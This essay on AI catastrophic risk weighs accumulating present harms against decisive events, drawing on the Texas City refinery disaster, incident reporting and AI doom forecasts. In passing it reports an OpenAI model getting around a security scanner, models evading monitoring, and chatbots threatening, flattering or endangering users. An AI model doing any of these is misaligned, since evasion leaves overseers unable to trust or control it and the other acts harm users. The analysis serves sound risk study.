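She borrowed her method from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a network affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads along the connections, grows as other parts fail or react, and may cross a threshold and abruptly change the whole network. When one power station fails, for instance, its neighbours may have to carry too much load and fail as well. Politics can have similar loops. A government that increases surveillance of its citizens may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance, and so weaken democracy.

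### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh's worked example is set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Five kinds of harm have been growing for years.

| Harm | The situation in 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Forged video and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Democratic decisions and a shared picture of events |
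| Insecurity | Criminals use household devices to attack power grids; small laboratories make deadlier pathogens with AI; people cannot tell real messages from forged ones | Infrastructure, national security and personal trust |
| Surveillance | Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves | Trust in government and open criticism |
| Economic destabilisation | Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone; the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth; rival American and Chinese blocs divide world trade | Incomes, markets and international cooperation |
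| Rights infringement | AI systems expose private data and single people out unfairly | Free expression and equal treatment |

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that attempts to restore order fail. Faults in AI systems that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and the collapse may become irreversible. Recovery fails because the earlier harms have damaged what a country would need to recover, such as money, working communications, public trust and allies able to help.

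Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but her example is an enormous one. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms add. A clearer test would be to compare the same blackout's effects in two societies, one with high trust and low unemployment and one without. Some of the harms also play little part in the scenario. The engineered pathogens never reappear after the blackout, and she counts rights infringements among the causes of the breakdown without explaining how they hinder recovery.

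She did consider the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answered that the modern world is far more connected, as people saw when COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble travels quickly, but it does little to show that people can't recover. Companies had vaccines within a year, partly because scientists in different countries could share data easily.

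### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that existing AI systems can make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. A risk factor in this sense can add to the danger without bringing down a society by itself. For example, a war between great powers might not end civilisation, but it could lead the countries involved to develop or use worse weapons.

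In one proposed causal chain, social media makes a pandemic deadlier. Companies that depend on advertising train recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees, to keep people on the site. Emotional posts, especially angry ones, hold attention well, so the systems show more of them. Users also see more of what they already agree with and become more polarised. Misinformation spreads more easily among polarised people, and propagandists exploit their divisions. Trust in government falls. When a dangerous virus arrives, quarantine, masks and vaccination all depend on that trust, so fewer people cooperate and more people die.

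To illustrate the effect on catastrophic risk with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance of an extremely dangerous pandemic in the next decade, and a 10% chance that the response to it fails so badly that society collapses. The combined risk is 0.2%. If distrust caused by AI raises the chance of failure to 15%, the combined risk rises to 0.3%, a 50% increase, even though AI had nothing to do with the virus.

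This argument is more modest than Kasirzadeh's, since it does not require AI harms to bring a whole civilisation to the edge of collapse. It also has some support from experience, because false stories about vaccines spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its weak point is the earlier step from recommender systems to distrust. Angry people may seek out angry posts whatever a program recommends, so it is hard to know how much of the distrust would disappear if companies changed these systems.

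Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judged rivalry between states to be the most important of the effects they studied. An AI arms race could raise tensions between nuclear powers, make biological weapons more attractive, and encourage developers to neglect safety. In their diagram, arrows link this rivalry to five of the six sources of existential risk, but link surveillance only to the danger of a lasting repressive regime. They called such comparisons speculative, and the number of arrows is a poor guide to how strong each effect is. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the single arrow from surveillance might matter as much as the five from rivalry.

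### Getting used to harm

Hendrycks and colleagues also argued, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), that ignoring present harms normalises them and could lead people to "drift into danger." Suppose a company releases a chatbot that threatens its users and faces no penalty. Its managers then have less reason to delay the next flawed product, and regulators come to expect such failures. When a much more dangerous system behaves oddly, the staff may treat that as ordinary too.

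This would raise the risk of takeover as well as collapse, since a careless developer could contribute to either. Hendrycks and colleagues also named four harms that AI could worsen until humanity could not recover: concentration of power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation. They wanted broad social measures alongside technical research on controlling AI.

They stated the normalisation argument in a sentence or two, however, and offered no measurements of developers' standards slipping in this way. OpenAI did something closer to the opposite in 2025, when it promised stricter release rules after users complained about its model's flattery. Both effects could be real, since standards may rise when people complain about a harm and slip when they overlook it. If so, publicising a failure has some value even before anyone knows how to fix it.

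### Losing influence without a disaster

In the 2040 scenario, people suffer for years before the collapse. By contrast, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control of their future while life seems to be getting better.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they need those people. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, so companies depend on workers, and workers have money to spend on what they want. Governments depend on taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

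AI could end this dependence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a competitor that does not. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, much as some governments funded by oil can neglect theirs. Automated security forces could put down protests that human soldiers might have joined. These changes reinforce one another, because companies can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that let them automate more. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its instructions.

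Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may remain wealthy and enjoy low crime and efficient public services, but they have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities because AI-run businesses can pay more for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction.

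This is a problem for the continuity claim because the process can happen without discrimination, fraud or bad advice, and fixing those harms might even speed it up. After the Dutch scandal, a welfare office has good reason to hesitate before letting software decide who receives benefits. If engineers build a system that treats every family fairly and explains its decisions, the office loses one of its best reasons to keep human staff. Work on present harms would help mainly where it keeps people necessary or in charge, for instance by protecting workers' bargaining power or reserving certain decisions for people.

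Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of that kind, including taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect companies to try to get around any limit that costs them money, and they expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, disputes that everyone would lose power. Some people would still own companies and other assets after wages had disappeared, and AI could invest on their behalf. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. According to the essay, the more convincing versions of the argument therefore end with a small group of people holding extreme power or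 depend on misaligned AI. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as those other catastrophes. It also recommends postponing most work on the problem, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond.

Kulveit and colleagues had already answered parts of this. They cite English landowners, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also point out that people who live on state payments instead of wages have less leverage over the state. Waiting is risky too, because voting and protest may lose their force before most people see what is wrong. The essay is more persuasive about a small ruling group, but permanent rule by a few hundred people would also be a catastrophe.

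### Repair and thresholds

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised both accounts for leaving out much of what people do when a technology hurts them. In both, he argued, one bad change reinforces the next and hardly anyone fights back. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. The European Union's tradition of social security may also let it absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere, so he thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

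Jedlička is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allowed for partial recoveries and wanted research on how to tell when a society's self-correction is about to fail. Opposition isn't always reassuring either, because people might fight each other over a harmful development instead of stopping it. Jedlička himself expects that anticipation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

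A simple invented model shows why repair matters so much. Let *D* be the accumulated damage to a society, *h* the new damage each year, and *r* the share of existing damage that people repair each year. Then

*D* next year = (1 − *r*) × *D* + *h*

If *h* and *r* stay the same, the damage levels off at *h*/*r*. With 10 units of new damage a year and a repair rate of 20%, a society that starts undamaged never goes above 50 units. If the repair rate falls to 10%, the damage climbs towards 100. A society that collapses at 80 units would survive indefinitely in the first case and eventually collapse in the second. Harms can therefore continue forever without adding up to a catastrophe, unless they are very large or they reduce people's ability to make repairs.

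Nobody knows these quantities for a real society. Kasirzadeh left the value of the critical threshold to later research, and Kulveit and colleagues listed finding thresholds as an open question. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without a known threshold, nobody can tell how close a society is to collapse, and any bad year can seem to confirm the hypothesis.

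Kasirzadeh replied to the charge of excessive complexity by saying that the real world is complex, which is a reason to monitor it closely and build computer simulations of how harms interact. She also saw no inherent reason to consider accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind. The first reply is reasonable, but the second gives little help in estimating likelihood, because the lack of a reason to rank one danger below another is not evidence that they are equally probable. Her scenario makes collapse conceivable, but one could also describe a society that suffers the same harms and recovers.

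Researchers have begun to look for early signs in everyday use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, examines cases in which people come away with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically their own. Deferring to a chatbot does not by itself count as disempowerment in the study. According to the paper, for such cases to lead to the larger danger, people working with AI would have to produce results that fit human values less well, and they would have to outcompete people working without it. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a finding.

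Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a long series of chatbot conversations may make someone more isolated even if every reply looks harmless. But the person may have turned to the chatbot because they were already isolated. The researchers want studies that follow users over time and compare them with suitable controls. They concede that repeated use does not establish harm, and cite research in which AI companions briefly made people less lonely.

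### Which present harms weaken recovery?

One way to sort present harms is by whether they damage something a country would need after a severe shock. Cyberattacks are the clearest case, because a hospital that has lost its records or a city that has lost its water supply is less able to cope with anything else. A cyberattack can also be the shock itself. Forged video and propaganda plausibly do damage too, by making people less likely to believe a true warning and act on it, but nobody has measured how large this effect is.

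Surveillance belongs in the accumulation scenario if governments use it to silence the people who find and correct mistakes. The Dutch benefits scandal did terrible damage to families, but a regulator and a parliamentary inquiry were able to investigate it, and the government began to compensate the victims. A government that could intimidate all its critics might have continued the same practices for decades.

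Job losses are harder to classify. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) draws on Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to argue that a decline in shared prosperity and poorer learning could polarise societies and lead to catastrophe through a chain of effects. The risk would depend largely on how fast jobs disappeared and whether governments supported the people who lost them.

Other harms are serious but have little to do with recovery. The American hospital program deprived sick people of extra care, and a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide does terrible harm to a family. Neither makes a country noticeably less able to restore its power supply or contain an epidemic. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social harm of AI has existential implications. These harms are still worth preventing for the sake of the people who suffer them. But they can affect recovery if they become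 widespread enough. If biased software treated a whole community so badly that its members stopped trusting doctors, they might also refuse a vaccine in the next pandemic.

### What to do first

If present harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, governments should give priority to those that weaken society's ability to recover, and should also pay for recovery measures such as backup power and unemployment insurance. The resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan favour would serve the same purpose. Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do to detect risks that affect many banks at once. Gradual disempowerment would require other measurements, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make.

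If most catastrophic risk comes from decisive events, most work on present harms would help very little. A country with honest media, full employment and fair software could still quickly lose control to a superintelligent system. For that danger, Kasirzadeh recommends international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers, and emergency plans agreed in advance by several countries. Greater public trust might make such controls easier to negotiate, but it would not replace them.

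She wants governments to do both, and researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms compound as to the failures of superintelligence. Equal attention makes sense for research, because so little is known about how harms compound and studies are cheap compared with the damage they might prevent. That does not mean governments should divide their whole budgets equally. A government that cannot tell which path is more likely could start with measures that help on both. For example, power grids that could withstand a cyberattack would have prevented the scenario's 2040 blackout, and would also be harder for a misaligned system to seize.

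## The Texas City refinery: does a good record on small accidents prevent large ones?

Factory managers acted on a version of the continuity claim decades before anyone applied it to AI. They thought that cut fingers and explosions had the same causes, such as carelessness and poor supervision, so a company that prevented one would also prevent the other. This differs from the accumulation scenario, in which the harms themselves add up to a catastrophe. Researchers can check the managers' belief against the records of thousands of workplaces and some real disasters, which nobody can yet do for AI.

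### Heinrich's triangle

The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published his results in 1931. After studying tens of thousands of accident reports, he concluded that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety trainers draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top and the 300 injury-free accidents at the bottom.

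*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates the ratio from a second idea people took from Heinrich, which is that minor and major accidents have similar causes. The practical advice depends on the second idea. Someone who trips over a hose may recover their balance, sprain a wrist or fracture their skull, depending on luck, and moving the hose prevents all three. If every accident were like that, a company that prevented half of its small accidents would also prevent half of its large ones.

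The ratio alone can't establish this. A city might have 300 parking offences for every bank robbery, but preventing parking offences would not prevent robberies. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are no longer available. It also doesn't hold everywhere. In confined spaces, such as tanks and sewers, a 1991 count found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Yorio and Moore report that some studies find the same causes for minor and severe accidents, while others find different ones.

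### The explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, the third-largest in the United States, were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the accident, found that the workers pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off.

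The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three safety valves. These released the liquid into a drum with a tall open chimney, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off escaping fuel. Liquid shot out of the chimney, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which BP had put 121 feet from the drum.

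### Personal safety and process safety

BP then appointed an outside panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished two kinds of safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and equipment failures, which can release dangerous material or cause explosions that kill many people at once. Handrails and seat belts improve personal safety but do not prevent a tower from overflowing.

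BP judged its refineries mainly by a measure of personal safety, the recordable injury rate:

injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of injuries per hundred workers. BP counted each death as one injury. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 40 minor injuries one year, for a rate of 2. If it has 25 minor injuries the next year and an explosion kills 15 people, the rate is still 2.

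In July 2004, managers at Texas City told a senior BP executive that the refinery's injury rate was its "best ever". Yet material escaped from the refinery's equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

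The panel found the same mistake at the other refineries. BP had a fairly effective system for personal safety, and its managers took falling injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable too, which gave them "a false sense of confidence". Other companies also judged process safety by injury rates.

Managers had more information than the injury rate. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's own business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. BP had also set targets for cutting budgets by 25% in 1999 and again for 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The injury rate probably did its harm by giving managers under pressure to save money a respectable reason to discount the warnings. The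 consultants noticed a further incentive to neglect maintenance, since injuries counted against the managers in charge at the time, while an accident caused by that neglect might happen after they had moved to another job.

### The small accidents that mattered

Texas City had small accidents that could have warned BP. Eight serious releases of flammable material had come from the same chimney in earlier years. The board's report is inconsistent about the response, but BP and the previous owner, Amoco, investigated at most two of the releases as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the unit's startups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge. These events were milder versions of what happened in March 2005. Overfilling a tower hurts nobody if there is no explosion, so those startups could not have affected the injury rate.

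Heinrich's triangle included accidents without injury, and these were the ones worth counting. But employees feared punishment for reporting problems, and managers often did little about the reports they received. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the improvements recommended in its process safety investigations.

The government regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. The board said this had reduced OSHA's attention to rare catastrophes. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the danger of a major accident. Few of its inspectors were trained to fully inspect such a complex plant. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations and fined BP $21 million.

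OSHA's record is some evidence against the institution-building version of the continuity claim. The agency had decades of experience, legal powers and rules on process safety. But its experience with common injuries had not given it enough people who could judge the risk of an explosion, and its choice of where to inspect led it away from that risk.

### Chemical plants

One refinery cannot show how often a good injury record is misleading. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) looked for a general pattern by matching injury records with major accident reports for 1,086 American facilities that stored dangerous chemicals. The records covered 1996 to 2000. One of the researchers, Isadore Rosenthal, also served on the Baker panel.

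Fifty-three facilities reported an accident that involved a death, an evacuation, people sheltering indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. Their injury rates were 24% lower than those of the other facilities, partly because of differences in industry. Poultry processors have many injuries and relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have the reverse.

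Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score:

total hazard = Σ log₂(largest amount of a chemical on site / legal reporting threshold)

The sum covers every regulated chemical, so doubling the amount of any one adds a point. After allowing for this score, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and major accidents. Facilities with more than ten injuries a year per hundred workers may have had more accidents that hurt people, but the evidence was weak. With so few major accidents, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Its results still count against the belief that a low injury rate is enough to show that a chemical plant is safe from major accidents.

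### Mines

Heinrich's idea does better in mining. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and asked whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there the next. At least one miner died in 668 of the yearly records. If *p* is the probability of a fatal year and *N* is the number of accidents of some kind in the previous year, their simplest model was

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bN*

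Each additional accident multiplies the odds of a death, *p*/(1 − *p*), by exp(*b*). Large mines have more accidents of every kind because more people work there, so Yorio and Moore also ran a model that controlled for hours worked and for the other kinds of accident.

| Each additional event in the previous year | Odds of a fatal year multiplied by | After allowing for hours and other events |
|---|---|---|
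| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser injury needing more than first aid | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Ordinary injuries seemed to predict deaths mostly because larger mines had more of both. After adjusting for hours worked, a measure of mine size, disabling injuries, events without injury and total workdays lost to injury still predicted deaths. A mine that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with a mine of similar size that lost none. Because hours and injuries rise together, the adjustment may also hide some of the true effect, so Yorio and Moore reported results with and without it.

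*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) used the same records to compare the causes of deaths and injuries. Handling materials accounted for about a third of the injuries that led to missed workdays, but it was not among the ten main causes of death. Haulage equipment caused 29% of deaths and only 10% of those injuries. A mine could therefore train its workers to lift materials properly and report far fewer injuries, yet leave its deadliest hazard unchanged.

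The events without injury are more informative, probably because the government chose which ones mines must report. The list includes roof falls, explosions, flooding and fires lasting more than half an hour. Nearly three-quarters of the recorded events were roof falls, any of which might have killed someone standing underneath. Mines reported only 22,140 events without injury, compared with almost 149,000 non-fatal injuries, which is far from Heinrich's ratio of 300 events without injury to 29 injuries.

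The mining study is mainly about accidents that kill one person. Moore and colleagues counted the Upper Big Branch explosion of 2010, which killed 29 miners, as a single fatal event so that one disaster would not distort the results. The study therefore cannot show whether small accidents predict disasters on that scale.

National figures also suggest that injuries can fall without deaths falling too. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recorded American workplace injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. The comparison is rough because the number of deaths, unlike the injury rate, also depends on how many people have jobs. The institute proposes redesigning the triangle so that companies focus most on minor incidents that could have killed someone.

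### Near misses in aviation

Aviation already works much like this. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that the industry calls an event an accident if it causes death or substantial damage, and an incident if it substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. Specialists investigate both the equipment and what people did, and other airlines can learn from the findings.

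Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The paper attributes this partly to constant self-examination, but aircraft and training also improved, so it is unclear from the figure how much of the gain came from studying incidents. Studying them can be expected to help somewhat, because the same faulty wire may cause a cockpit fire that goes out or one that brings down an aircraft. An airline would not find that fault by counting only its baggage handlers' back injuries.

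### When a small accident is a warning

Small accidents are useful warnings of large ones when the two share at least some causes. Suppose a share *s* of the risk of disaster comes from causes that also produce small accidents, and a safety programme removes a fraction *f* of those causes. The risk of disaster then falls by *s* × *f*. Halving the shared causes would therefore halve the risk if they account for all of it, but reduce it by only 5% if they account for a tenth.

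The programme can also increase the total risk. If managers neglect maintenance because the record has improved, and this raises the other nine-tenths of the risk by 10%, the total rises by 4% even though small accidents have fallen. Texas City seems to have had this kind of problem, although nobody can put real numbers on it.

Many routine cyberattacks happen in the same way as large ones. But a chatbot's offensive answers have little in common with a loss of control, so a drop in them would be poor evidence about that danger. The OpenAI model that found a way around a security scanner is a closer equivalent of an overfilled tower. It apparently did no serious damage, but a more dangerous system might take similar steps to escape its developer's control.

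### AI incident reports

Few writers on AI seem to have applied Heinrich's triangle or the Texas City case directly. They more often draw on nuclear power and aviation, whose reporting systems some researchers have studied as models for reporting AI accidents and near misses, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on several industrial and social disasters. It distinguishes losses from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss but haven't yet, and argues that AI developers pay too little attention to designing hazards out of a system. BP could have removed a hazard at Texas City by moving the trailers, which would have saved lives even if nobody had foreseen how the tower would fail.

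The AI Incident Database was partly modeled on aviation's records. Its entries include a security robot that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). These are mostly the AI equivalent of personal injuries. The database also accepts near misses, but volunteers maintain it, and it has no investigators with access to company records. If a model got around its monitoring inside a laboratory without doing damage, the incident would probably appear in the database only if the company or an employee made it public.

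Counting these cases would not be enough to forecast a catastrophe. Past incidents are of limited use for predicting future risks when rare catastrophes make up most of the danger, according to a report for BSEE, the US offshore drilling regulator. But they can still reveal a broken safeguard, as the releases at Texas City could have done.

Companies also need a reason to report near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the European Union's AI Act by separating it from legal liability and having an independent body investigate, as aviation does. California's SB 53 instead makes developers report some near misses to the same state government that can fine them, and provides no independent investigators. If few reports arrive, officials will have trouble telling whether few incidents occurred or companies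 failed to report them.

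## How well are catastrophic scenarios understood?

Investigators could tell which small accidents at Texas City mattered because they knew how an overfilled tower leads to an explosion. Nobody understands AI catastrophes that well. No AI system has seized a country's power stations or helped to kill a million people, so anyone who says that fixing a present-day problem would prevent such a disaster is partly guessing how the disaster would happen. Researchers have tried to turn these guesses into probabilities, but their estimates differ enormously. Both sides of the dispute about present harms have cited this lack of knowledge to support their positions.

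### Estimates from nearly zero to 99.99%

The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear dangers, so their answers probably reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of AI.

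The Forecasting Research Institute questioned another panel in May and June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives separate estimates for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it soon matches or surpasses the best people at nearly everything. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts judge 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

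Single-number estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and gave his own estimate, which CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Scribner (2026) collected several other estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave no number but thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

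| Whose estimate | What would have to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half of answers from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%; middle half from almost zero to 1% |
| Experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of the world's people by 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
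| Delphi experts, late 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | AI causes "doom", which people define differently | 10–20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | AI causes "doom" | 99.99% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. In the Delphi study, an event could count as catastrophic by causing $100 billion in losses, about five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and leave nearly everyone alive. But both groups in the tournament answered the same question about AI, and a fairly worried expert's estimate was still at least a hundred times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster. Months of debate changed few minds, even though participants could earn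 money for persuading others. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess."

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. They considered three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

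One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is induction from past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Forecasters have tried several reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

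A risk can also be estimated by deduction from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can extend that relationship to asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity, whose impacts they have never observed, and use physics to estimate the damage. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations of how much computing power would match a human brain. Even if those were right, they would not show whether people could control the resulting system.

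That leaves subjective judgment, which the forecaster might defend with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a track record is no help with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *f*, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A standard penalty, the Brier score, is

(*f* − *o*)²

and a lower average is better. Imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's average penalty is higher by only about 0.0000003. Luck affects the scores so much more that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure of seeing the better one ahead.

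A tester could catch a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare risks by collecting enough forecasts of rare events, so the conclusion that nobody can detect this habit goes too far. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If those forecasts were accurate, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For AI extinction, however, there are no comparable events to collect, and skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over. The argument that the habit can't be detected depends mostly on this lack of comparable events.

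It is still a strong argument against treating the numbers as measurements. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Gold (2026) made the same complaint about Hubinger's estimate. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company assume it is an expert finding, but no field has a record of predicting such events. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

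They objected to basing public policy on forecasts. They argued that a government that restricts what people may do with AI owes those people reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard. They did not object to companies using forecasts privately or to academics studying them.

### What forecasts are still good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk negligible, a reader may take that to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. With numbers, readers can see who disagrees with whom and by how much.

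Numbers can also connect a distant disaster with events that people will observe sooner. If *A* is some warning event and *X* is the catastrophe, a consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

P(*X*) = P(*A*) × P(*X* if *A* happens) + P(not *A*) × P(*X* if *A* doesn't happen)

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI-assisted attack will black out a large country by 2030, and such an attack would raise her estimate to 11%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 6% if no such attack happens by then. A sceptic might start at 0.1%, give the attack a 1% chance and say that it would raise his estimate to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who can't agree on the chance of catastrophe may find a smaller question whose answer would greatly change at least one of their estimates.

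Forecasts of single events can be useful too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. During the same weeks, some newspaper writers confidently predicted that it wouldn't happen.

This is a good defence of forecasting, but it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Wars have happened many times, the question about Ukraine had a deadline, and everyone could see the troops. Forecasters of AI extinction have none of these advantages. They can offer a government a list of warning events and a record of how well they predicted those events, which would be more useful than another estimate of the probability of extinction.

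### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a different solution. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Judging from the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star might be one in three. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

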